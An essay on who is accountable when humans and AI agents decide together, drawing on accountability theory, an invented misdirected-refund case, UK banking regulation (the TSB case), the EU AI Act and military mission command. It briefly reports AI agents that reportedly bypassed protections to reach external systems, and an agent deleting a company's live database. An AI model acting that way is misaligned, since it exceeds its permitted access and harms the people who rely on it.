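# Who Is Accountable When Many Humans and AI Agents Decide Together

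## What accountability means and how it is lost when many decide

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made the property holders of England give a count of their possessions. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. Accountability is difficult in large organisations because a decision passes through many people before it takes effect, and often no one person decided all of it.

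AI agents divide a decision among even more participants. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by using other software to do things like search a database, send a message or move money. A company may connect several agents, buy some of them from outside and put a few employees in charge of the rules. If the outcome harms someone, each of those employees may have done only something small and defensible, and nobody can fine or shame the software that did the rest.

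### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to press the minister. Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information.

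Under this definition, a complete log of an AI agent's actions is a form of transparency. It helps a forum but doesn't require anyone to appear before one. Orders and spending limits are forms of control because they direct conduct in advance, whereas accountability concerns past conduct.

Authority is the right to decide or act, and its holder can delegate it. Voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Each is accountable to whoever delegated to them, so a minister who hands a decision to an official still has to explain it to parliament.

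Responsibility is a looser word than accountability. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses: being a cause of an event, having a task or duty that goes with a role, being liable in law, and being morally open to praise or blame. Here, someone is responsible for an outcome if they deserve credit or blame for it, or if it was their task to see to it. An AI system can be a cause, and engineers can assign it tasks. But Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear duties, liability or blame, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently.

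Liability, the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, can exist without moral fault, and a person at fault may not be liable. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) says a liability gap exists when the law holds no one liable or holds the wrong actor liable, such as whichever human operator was nearest. Having several liable actors or legal regimes can have a similar effect, because each actor can then shift blame to another actor or point to another regime.

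### A refund that goes to a stranger

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that divide a task, exchange instructions or results, and act through software tools. In an invented example, a shop uses such a system to handle refunds. A customer, Anna Keller, returns a sofa and writes to ask for her 4,000 euros back. Her message goes to an orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among other agents. The orchestrator requests the customer record for "Anna Keller" from a retrieval agent. The shop has two customers with that name, and the retrieval agent returns the other one's record, including her bank details.

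The orchestrator then checks the amount against the shop's refund policy, which allows refunds of up to 5,000 euros without human approval. One manager wrote that policy and another supervises it. The amount is within the limit, so the orchestrator sends it with the bank details to a payments agent, which the shop bought from a vendor. The payments agent confirms that the account exists and transfers the 4,000 euros to a stranger. The real Anna Keller complains a week later.

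For the three agents in the table, "knew" means only that the information was in their input.

| Party | Knew | Controlled | Could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Anna Keller's message with her order number; the record that came back | The division of the task; what each agent received | The payment, by matching the order number to the record |
| Retrieval agent | A name; both records under it | The choice of record | The mix-up, by returning both records or a query |
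| Payments agent | An account number and a sum | The transfer itself | Payments to invalid accounts, and so not this one |
| Vendor | How its agent checks payments; nothing about the shop's customers | The checks built into the agent | The payment, had it added a check on the order |
| Manager who wrote the policy | That customers can share a name; little about how the agents search | The 5,000-euro limit | The payment, with a lower limit |
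| Manager who supervises | A daily list of refunds and sums | The power to pause the system | Later errors; this one only by opening the record in time |

Two more parties stand behind these six: the shop as a company and the developer of the language model on which the orchestrator runs. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer, here the shop, puts it to use. None of the people who can be held accountable saw the mismatch between order number and record, the one fact that would have exposed the error. Only the orchestrator had that information, and it cannot be held accountable.

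Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) explain in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent carries out any request that does not trip a safety rule. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding therefore passes from one agent to the next, each acting as "an unthinking router". They want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a human to verify it, and they call for stricter safeguards on irreversible tasks, such as financial trades, than on drafting an email. Two identical names would create this kind of ambiguity. In medicine, where the stakes are higher, *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (2026) reviewed 21 publications and lists among their recurring concerns the spread of errors between agents and the difficulty of attributing those errors.

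### The problem of many hands

These problems existed before AI. Dennis Thompson (1980), a political theorist, observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. This is the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual responses, blaming the person at the top and blaming the whole group. Instead, he proposed judging each person by whether their act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion.

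The criteria are stronger than they look because they rule out excuses people offer against them. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, since one official can replace another. But if it excuses one official, it also excuses every possible replacement, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary to the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. Under this test, the manager who set the refund limit cannot use the excuse that any colleague would have set the same one.

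Ignorance is not a much better excuse. Executives can be accountable for a subordinate's mistake they didn't foresee, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. Anyone who lets software pay out 5,000 euros based on a name search should expect that some customers share a name, even if they didn't predict the two Anna Kellers.

Thompson concedes that after an oil spill or a banking collapse, one can assign every individual their full share of blame and still find that the harm exceeds the sum of their faults. A misdirected refund is probably not such a case, since two or three modest faults account for it. For the remainder, he proposes "design responsibility". The organisation names overseers to look for dangerous structures and change them or recommend changes, and if they neglect the job, everyone knows whom to blame for the next disaster. These overseers must be independent, but they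 must also know the organisation well, which tends to make them dependent on friends inside it. Thompson admits this tension, and also the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

### The responsibility gap

Thompson's officials each had some control over what happened. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), asks what follows when no human had enough control. On his account, a person is responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The usual rule for machines is based on these conditions. The manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

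Matthias tests the rule on a vehicle that a technician steers across Mars from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns as it goes, storing pictures of the terrain it has crossed with an estimate of how hard each stretch was. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle's choice depended on experience it gathered on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error must make errors in order to work, so its errors are no longer simply defects for which its maker is responsible. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

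The strength of Matthias's argument depends on which act is being judged. It is strong for the act it addresses, the machine's particular error. In a footnote on adaptive elevators, however, he allows that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such a machine without proper warning of its dangers, which shifts the question from what the machine did to who put it to use. He doubts that this shift helps much, because there may be no safer machine to choose. A human expert also cannot always check the output. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer, meant for rural areas precisely because they have no pathologist.

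### Four gaps, and how they come apart

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described one of several responsibility gaps, and that learning machines are only one source of them. Complicated organisations and opaque software can also create these gaps when no machine is learning, as in the refund case.

Their *culpability gap* is the one Matthias had in mind. It opens when something goes wrong and everyone has a legitimate excuse, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented it. The *moral accountability gap* opens when people cannot explain their actions to one another, whether or not anyone is to blame. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis. (This notion is wider than Bovens's, since it requires no forum with power over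 the doctor.) The *public accountability gap* opens when a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, for example because discretion has moved from caseworkers to programmers at a private contractor who will not disclose how their system works. The *active responsibility gap* concerns preventing future harm. People who design, manage or use a system may not realise that this is their job, or may lack the ability or will to do it.

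One gap can stay open while others close. Suppose engineers reconstruct exactly why the retrieval agent chose the wrong Anna Keller. The shop can then give her an explanation, but the culpability gap may remain open because the explanation doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the choice. Conversely, a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable for the civilians it unlawfully kills, even if no one can ever explain what went on inside it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude from this that explainable AI is neither sufficient nor necessary to close the gaps.

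Compensation closes none of the four gaps. Under a no-fault scheme, the shop's insurer could repay Anna Keller the next morning even though nobody had explained anything and the same search was still running. Active responsibility can be missing even when there is no harm to blame anyone for or compensate, as when a reckless design has not yet hurt anyone. Public accountability can also fail by itself. It hardly applies to a private shop, but if a tax office ran these three agents, the contractor's engineers might explain the error to one another and still refuse to explain it to taxpayers.

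But the gaps affect one another. People whom an organisation has trained to know a system's limits, and who accept a duty to guard against them, have fewer excuses later, so work on active responsibility also narrows the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci build this into a design requirement called tracing. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what the system can and cannot do and recognise that others may rightly hold her to account for the action. The refund system fails this requirement because the vendor understands the payments agent but does not know what the shop sends it, and the two managers, who might accept being held to account, do not understand the search.

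### Whether AI adds a new problem

If untrained managers and silent contractors cause so much of the trouble, the responsibility gap may be an old problem involving new technology. Llorca Albareda (2024) argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that it is. The supposed gap depends on a failure of control by an agent, so he asks what sort of agent the AI system is. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, the humans and the machine form a responsible collective, and the problem belongs to the theory of group agency, which asks whether a group can itself be to blame. If it is a moral agent without responsibility, or not a moral agent at all, only the humans can be responsible, and since there are many of them, this is the problem of many hands. The full version of the paper (2025) concludes that the gap reduces to one of these two older problems, depending on how one conceives of AI agency.

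Anyone who agrees with Porter and colleagues that AI systems bear no moral responsibility therefore faces the problem of many hands. Recent writers reach the same problem through other arguments. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gaps to fragmented institutions. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace a machine's "decision" to delete a company's live database back to the humans who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. The refund can likewise be traced to a person who chose to let a name search trigger a payment.

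The reduction seems right about where to look, but a gap that turns out to be a case of many hands may still be a gap, since Thompson himself found that the shares of blame sometimes don't add up to the harm. Matthias could add that each machine that learns in use makes the human shares smaller. Llorca Albareda grants that AI creates new things to be responsible for, namely large databases and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

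### Who decides and who answers

If the problem lies largely among the humans, its severity depends on how they arrange decision-making and accountability, which people easily confuse. Decision-making is decentralised when several people or agents each have authority over part of the outcome, and accountability is decentralised when several people each have to account for it. Either can be decentralised without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

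A shop owner who personally approves every refund makes all the decisions and is solely accountable for them. People rarely dispute whom to ask about a refund, but the shop issues few of them.

When many people decide, one person can be made to answer for all of them. Bovens calls this strategy hierarchical, and ministers answer to parliament for thousands of civil servants in this way. The shop could adopt it by making one director answer for every refund, whichever agent or employee caused the error. A court or a customer would then know whom to approach. Bovens objects that the penalty may be out of proportion to the fault. With automated systems, the person who answers can also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure over which she had little control. The company itself can instead be the one that answers, so that the forum does not have to search for individuals.

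When many decide together, one arrangement is for each participant to answer for their own contribution, as a doctor does before a disciplinary tribunal. Bovens considers this the fairest arrangement, but it also takes the most work, because someone must first establish who contributed what. In the refund case, that means obtaining logs from three agents, including the vendor's.

In the remaining combination, one decides and many answer for it. Collective punishment works this way, as when a single manager raises the refund limit and the whole department loses its bonus. Bovens accepts collective accountability for small bodies of equals such as cabinets. In other cases he finds it barely compatible with modern moral intuitions. His example is the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where collective accountability would treat the director who ordered secret accounts the same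 as a statistician who only processed the data.

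## The case for one named person who answers

*AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) quotes a 1979 IBM training manual as saying that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Companies have since dropped that conclusion and let software approve loans and pay refunds. But the premise still seems right, and if it is, a human must answer for what the software decides. One solution is Bovens's hierarchical strategy, in which the organisation names the accountable person in advance.

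When Anna Keller notices that her refund is missing, each party in the chain can give her a true account of its own part, but none of those accounts explains why a stranger has her money. If the shop has named someone to answer for refunds, that person has to collect the logs, question the vendor and explain the whole sequence. The job of working out what happened then moves from the customer, who can't see any of the records, to someone who can demand them. A regulator can also start with that person.

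Naming one person may help most before anything goes wrong, because someone who knows she will have to account for a failure has a reason to look for it early. Fines and reprimands give software no such reason. People who share a duty have a weaker reason than someone who holds it alone, and the economist Bengt Holmström proved a version of this for teams that divide a joint result among themselves. AI may weaken the motive further. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that people who use AI feel less responsible for the consequences of decisions. That evidence doesn't establish that naming one person solves the problem.

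A named person can also stop the system. In the refund system, the shop's managers and the vendor each control only a part. Someone with authority over the whole chain can halt it on suspicion alone, without first persuading a colleague that the fault lies in that colleague's part.

Finally, the named person has fewer excuses. Thompson had to work out afterwards which excuses each official could fairly use. Someone who accepted the post beforehand cannot say that a colleague wrote the policy or that the machine picked the record, because her job was to answer for both. This also partly answers Matthias. She had no control over the retrieval agent's particular error, but she did control whether an agent capable of such errors could trigger a payment.

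Bovens objected that the penalty may be out of proportion to the fault. Defenders of a single accountable person can answer this by separating explanation from punishment. She has to explain everything that happens in her area, but she can be punished only for what she herself did or failed to do. British banking regulation works roughly this way.

### What three sets of rules require

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016 to make senior people at regulated firms more individually accountable, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, shows how the regime works. The Authority supervises the safety and soundness of British banks. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what they are accountable for, and the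 bank keeps a map of how its executives divide these duties. A catch-all role covers any executive who is the most senior person responsible for an area but holds no other role under the regime. Abarca held this role for information technology.

A conduct rule requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements, but they do not have to guarantee the outcome. In Abarca's case, the PRA asked whether his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position. Hiring a supplier is no defence, because senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

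The regime therefore requires several named people, each accountable for a defined area, rather than one who answers for the whole bank. The bank remains liable alongside them. Two people can even share a single duty, as when TSB split responsibility for the PRA's outsourcing rules between Abarca and another senior manager.

The EU's AI Act addresses accountability through human oversight. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system, whom the Act calls the provider, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training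 and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk.

Neither article requires one named person, so a deployer could assign oversight to one employee or to several. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. It allows exceptions in policing and border control. More importantly, the legal duties fall on the developer and the deployer, which are usually companies, and the employee who oversees the system is one of the safeguards they must provide. She may have to answer to her employer, but the Act does not make her answer to the regulator in the company's place.

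These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI embedded in products, the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and both articles are in those sections.

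In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, from the law firm CMS, describes it as a best-practice guide. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps, which are to assess the risks and limit what agents may do, ensure human accountability at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and use transparency and training to help users act responsibly. None of the four steps specifies a single accountable person, so a company could presumably make a different employee accountable at each critical point.

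The British regime is the only one of the three that makes a named individual answer personally to a regulator. Its record is therefore the best available test of the idea, although it covers banks, not AI agents.

### TSB and the supplier's assurance

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. After a takeover bid from the Spanish bank Sabadell, TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, decided to move to a new platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would design, build, test and operate it. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, eleven of which supplied critical or important functions, and TSB had no direct contracts with any of them. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company. At TSB, he was accountable for the migration and responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

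In October 2017, TSB's board received a report warning that the bank still could not understand the risks in everything SABIS was to provide, including the subcontractors' work. Services that TSB had already moved, such as mobile banking and cash machines, were having problems. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB nonetheless did not reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest, and that Abarca did not ensure that the bank did so.

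On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the move, SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. The next day, it wrote to Abarca that three had confirmed, that it expected no trouble with the fourth, and that it felt "comfortable" about the remaining tests. The fourth confirmed on 10 April, the day TSB's board was meeting to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds platform. Most of the subcontractors' confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS did not pass them on to TSB at the time, and Abarca did not ask for updated ones. On 17 April, he attested in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation could be relied on. The board never received SABIS's letter, although the memorandum recommending the move ran to 972 pages.

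TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. Going back to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took TSB until December to resolve. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

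In December 2022, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat their customers, fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, according to a Bank of England news release. In April 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620. It started from £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income, and took off 30% because he settled.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him for failing to check what he was told, not simply because the platform failed. SABIS's letter and the subcontractors' statements were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation", but he relied on them as evidence of finished work. He did not verify whether SABIS had critically assessed what its subcontractors told it. The subcontractors' contracts conformed to the PRA's rules, but TSB still had to supervise the work in practice. The direct causes of the platform's failure were mostly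 faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless.

Despite the chain of 85 subcontractors, the regulator still found one person at fault. It found the fault at the point where information from the whole chain reached Abarca and he vouched for it to the board. Chains of AI agents have such points too. An orchestrator may report that a task is complete because other agents have reported their parts complete. A manager who passes that report upwards without asking for test results does much the same as Abarca did.

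In other respects, the case is weaker support for relying on a named person. The regime was in force for the entire migration and did not prevent the failure, though it may have prevented others, which one case cannot show. Abarca was fined five years after the failure. The bank's fine was almost 600 times as large as his, and the bank, not Abarca, compensated the customers. The PRA also faulted TSB as an institution for relying unduly on a supplier from its own corporate group. Abarca's accountability added to the bank's by identifying a specific decision that a senior person should have made differently, but it could not have replaced the bank's accountability.

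### Autonomy as an excuse

Organisations that use AI agents now hear similar advice about naming a person who answers for decisions. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that, of the 29 experts who responded, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that the more people speak as if agents decide, the more easily firms and governments can "launder responsibility". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that such governance does not necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would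 not treat agents as autonomous decision makers in high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine elsewhere.

An expert could deny that agents are autonomous decision makers and still want a company, or several people, to answer for them, so this was not a vote for one accountable person. In their article, however, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe recommend that organisations "name a human accountable for every decision". They reason that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. But they also recommend governing the whole system, so that responsibility extends to the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it would be used for.

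SmarterArticles finds these recommendations in tension because naming someone is much easier than governing a system well. The TSB case suggests that the two are compatible when a regulator pursues both the institution and the individual. Without that pressure, an organisation could well name someone and leave the system poorly governed.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has focused on the organisation. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said on 8 October 2026 that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), a business that sets up an agent to email customers and update their records is responsible under data protection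 law, and for the most part the company that built the tool is not.

*The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, published on JD Supra, summarises an earlier ICO report that gave a reason for this. For the foreseeable future, organisations can control what an agent is authorised to do and what information it can access. An organisation that chose those limits can hardly treat what the agent does within them as somebody else's act.

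The October statement does not settle how the law applies in hard cases. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the ICO had made enquiries about agents that reportedly bypassed protections and reached external systems, but had found nobody in breach. The ICO also acknowledged that current ways of training AI models create technical difficulties in complying with data protection law, and it called for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code. Neely advises boards to name an accountable owner for every agent without waiting for new rules. This goes beyond what Nevinson said, though it may be sensible management. A company can name many owners and still comply poorly, and the ICO would hold the company responsible.

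### Knowledge, power and time

Abarca's case was comparatively clear because he had the knowledge, power and time that an accountable person needs. He knew that tests were unfinished. He chaired the committee that oversaw delivery of the migration and had been instrumental in postponing it the previous autumn. He had thirteen days between SABIS's letter and the board meeting that considered the final recommendation. If he had lacked any of the three, the PRA would have struggled to say which reasonable steps he had omitted, because it isn't reasonable to expect steps that a person cannot take.

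With AI agents, any of the three can be missing. The named person needs knowledge of which data and tools the agents can use, what they check before acting, and what testing has shown. She does not need to understand the inner workings of a language model, just as Abarca did not have to read SABIS's code. The information also has to reach her in a form that would reveal a problem. The supervising manager, for example, cannot tell from the daily list of refunds whether a payment went to the right Anna Keller.

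The named person needs more than access to an off switch. She has to be able to refuse a launch that the sales department wants, demand logs from a vendor, and keep the system off while engineers investigate, even when this costs the company money. Her authority to stop the system is worth little if using it would end her career.

Time is the condition that automation threatens most directly. A payments agent can transfer money in seconds, so nobody has a chance to intervene between the error and the loss. The named person has to build in a delay beforehand, for example by holding large refunds for a day or requiring approval when two records match. She also needs hours to inspect samples and follow up complaints, and her attention limits how many agents she can cover.

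An interview study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee describes accountability without these conditions. They spoke to 16 American workers who regularly used AI in healthcare, finance and management. In one arrangement, the system approves or denies a loan and the employee has to explain the result to the customer. One finance worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark", as SmarterArticles reports. The researchers picked contrasting cases from a small group, so the study does not show how common this is. But if a bank named such an employee as the accountable human, it would gain almost none of the benefits described above. She could not fully explain the decision or prevent the next error, and she would be a convenient scapegoat.

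It is hard to find one person in a large organisation who meets all three conditions. Someone senior enough to control the whole chain is usually too far from it to know the details, and the people who know the details rarely have that control. The Senior Managers regime offers a workable compromise by letting a senior manager rely on what others tell him, as long as he takes reasonable steps to find out how they know it.

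Under this compromise, if the manager checks carefully and harm occurs anyway, he has met the test, and possibly no individual will face a penalty. An organisation could avoid that by punishing the named person for every bad outcome, but it would then be punishing people for bad luck, and I expect capable candidates would refuse the job.

### Who answers for the refund

Neither of the shop's two managers is currently a good choice, because one knows too little about how the agents search and the other has no time to open every record. Just naming one of them on a form would give the shop someone to blame without fixing the faulty search.

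A better candidate is a director above both of them who decides whether the system runs, negotiates with the vendor and can order changes to any part of the chain. None of the three sets of rules requires the shop to appoint her, because the shop is not a bank, furniture refunds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and Singapore's framework is only guidance. Data protection law applies because the agents used another customer's bank details, but it places the main duty on the shop.

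The director would owe Anna Keller an explanation, and the shop would owe her 4,000 euros. Whether the director also deserves a penalty depends on what she did before the launch. A test with two identical names would probably have exposed the faulty search. If the vendor told her that its agent verifies accounts, and she never asked whether it compares the account with the order, she made Abarca's mistake. Suppose instead that she had required a match with the order number, tested it thoroughly and limited the sums at risk, and the orchestrator still skipped the check once. She would have to explain and correct the failure, but a fair employer would not punish her, and the shop would bear the loss.

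## Mission command: freedom to act below, accountability at the top

The director who answers for the shop's refunds cannot check each one, and the shop would gain little from automating them if she tried. Military commanders have long had a harder version of this problem. A general answers for what thousands of soldiers do in places he cannot see, and the radio may fail when they need new instructions. Under mission command, superiors set the purpose and limits and subordinates choose the method, but one person remains accountable for all their decisions.

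### What an order fixes and what it leaves open

The method comes from Prussia. In December 1858 a cabinet order warned Prussian commanders against interfering too early in their subordinates' decisions. Critics wanted uniform procedures and feared that officers with too much latitude would lose control of an infantry attack. Supporters of the method prevailed only after the German army had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and the army wrote it into its drill regulations of 1906. Germans call it *Auftragstaktik*, from the words for "task" and "tactics".

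Western armies adopted versions of mission command in the late twentieth century. In 2012, General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave it new prominence with a white paper (Jensen and Kwon, 2025, *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*). The US Army now lists seven principles for it. Officers and soldiers should be competent, trust one another and see the situation the same way. The commander gives them an intent and mission orders, which set a task but not a method. Subordinates then use disciplined initiative, and everyone accepts some risk.

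An invented order from a captain to a lieutenant shows how most of these principles work:

*Hold the bridge until 18:00 so that the ambulances can cross. Do not fire into the village on the far bank. Tell me at once if you see tanks or think you will lose the bridge.*

The captain has set a place, a time, a purpose, one prohibition and two events that the lieutenant must report. He decides everything else, including where his soldiers dig in and whether to post any of them across the river. The purpose matters most because it is still useful when the rest of the order no longer fits. Suppose a shell destroys the bridge at noon and the ambulances turn towards a ford a kilometre away. If the lieutenant knew only that he had to hold the bridge, he would have nothing left to do. Because he knows the purpose, he can move his platoon to the ford, though he still may not fire into the village.

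The captain's statement of what she wants to achieve, and why, is the commander's intent. The lieutenant's move to the ford is disciplined initiative, independent action that serves the intent and stays within the limits. This requires the captain to trust that the lieutenant is competent, and the lieutenant to trust that she will support a sensible decision that turns out badly. They also need to understand the situation the same way, so a subordinate often repeats the order in his own words before he starts.

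The German general Werner Widder wrote that the leader on the spot judges whether events have made an order obsolete, and must justify any departure from it afterwards. In Bovens's terms, the lieutenant is the actor and the forum is the captain, who may have trouble telling initiative from disobedience. At Königgrätz in 1866, Prince Frederick Charles of Prussia attacked the Austrians without authorisation and came close to disaster before the crown prince's army arrived.

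### Acting unless stopped

The US Navy uses a related method called command by negation. A ship's captain reports what he intends to do, adds "UNODIR", short for "unless otherwise directed", and goes ahead. His superior does not have to approve the plan but can stop it. The navy extended this method from single ships to whole task forces in the 1980s, when radar aircraft and satellites began to produce more information than one commander could act on.

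Under mission command, a superior may learn what a subordinate did only afterward. Under command by negation, the subordinate tells her first and proceeds unless she objects, so her silence is a decision and she can hardly plead ignorance later. But it is fair to hold her responsible for staying silent only if the notice included the fact that would have revealed the mistake and she had time to read it. If hundreds of machines report to her at once, she may be silent only because she is busy. When a weapon fires unless its operator vetoes the shot, the operator may have only seconds to decide. This danger became real in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

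### Why the commander still answers

Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer is responsible for her ship even when she is not on the bridge. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep in her cabin. Her absence is no excuse, because she had trained the crew. Filler adds that the navy removes captains who did not build a crew that could act responsibly without constant supervision, but does not punish captains for every failure.

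As with ministers and civil servants, an army officer who delegates a decision remains accountable to her superior, and her subordinate becomes accountable to her. The lieutenant at the bridge answers to his captain for how he used his freedom, and the captain answers to her own superior for giving it to him.

Commanders sometimes accept this responsibility without any finding of fault. Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Every report he had pointed the same way, so he might well have passed the "reasonable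 steps" test that Abarca failed.

A criminal court needs more than this to convict a commander. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, forces under the commander's effective control must have committed a crime, such as murder or pillage in war, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly. Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish the crimes, which rank alone does not prove. The court must also find that the commander knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known. (The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a stricter wording, "had reason to know", which its judges took to require information that would have alerted the commander.) The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to authorities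 who could investigate and prosecute.

Jean-Pierre Bemba's case tested how this applies to a distant commander. Bemba led an armed movement in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in 2002 he sent troops to the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion. Trial judges found that his soldiers had murdered, raped and pillaged there. They convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two.

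The majority found that part of the conviction went beyond the charges, and that the trial judges had been wrong about the measures Bemba took because they gave too little weight to how hard it was to investigate and prosecute soldiers in a foreign country from a distance. Bemba had taken some steps, including an inquiry and trials of a few soldiers, and the majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure.

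The acquittal rested on what the commander could reasonably have done, and it did not establish that a distant commander lacks control. Even so, a commander who sends troops where he can't easily supervise them may now have less to answer for in court than one who stays close. A military superior or a parliament can correct for this by asking why he sent them on those terms. It is just as useful to ask a manager why she connected software agents she has no means of checking.

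### Practice and the pull of the data feed

Armies have often praised mission command more than they have practised it. The historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that independent action was the exception in small units. Better communications and commanders who led from the front allowed close supervision. A German training document from 1944 put departures from orders at about 5%.

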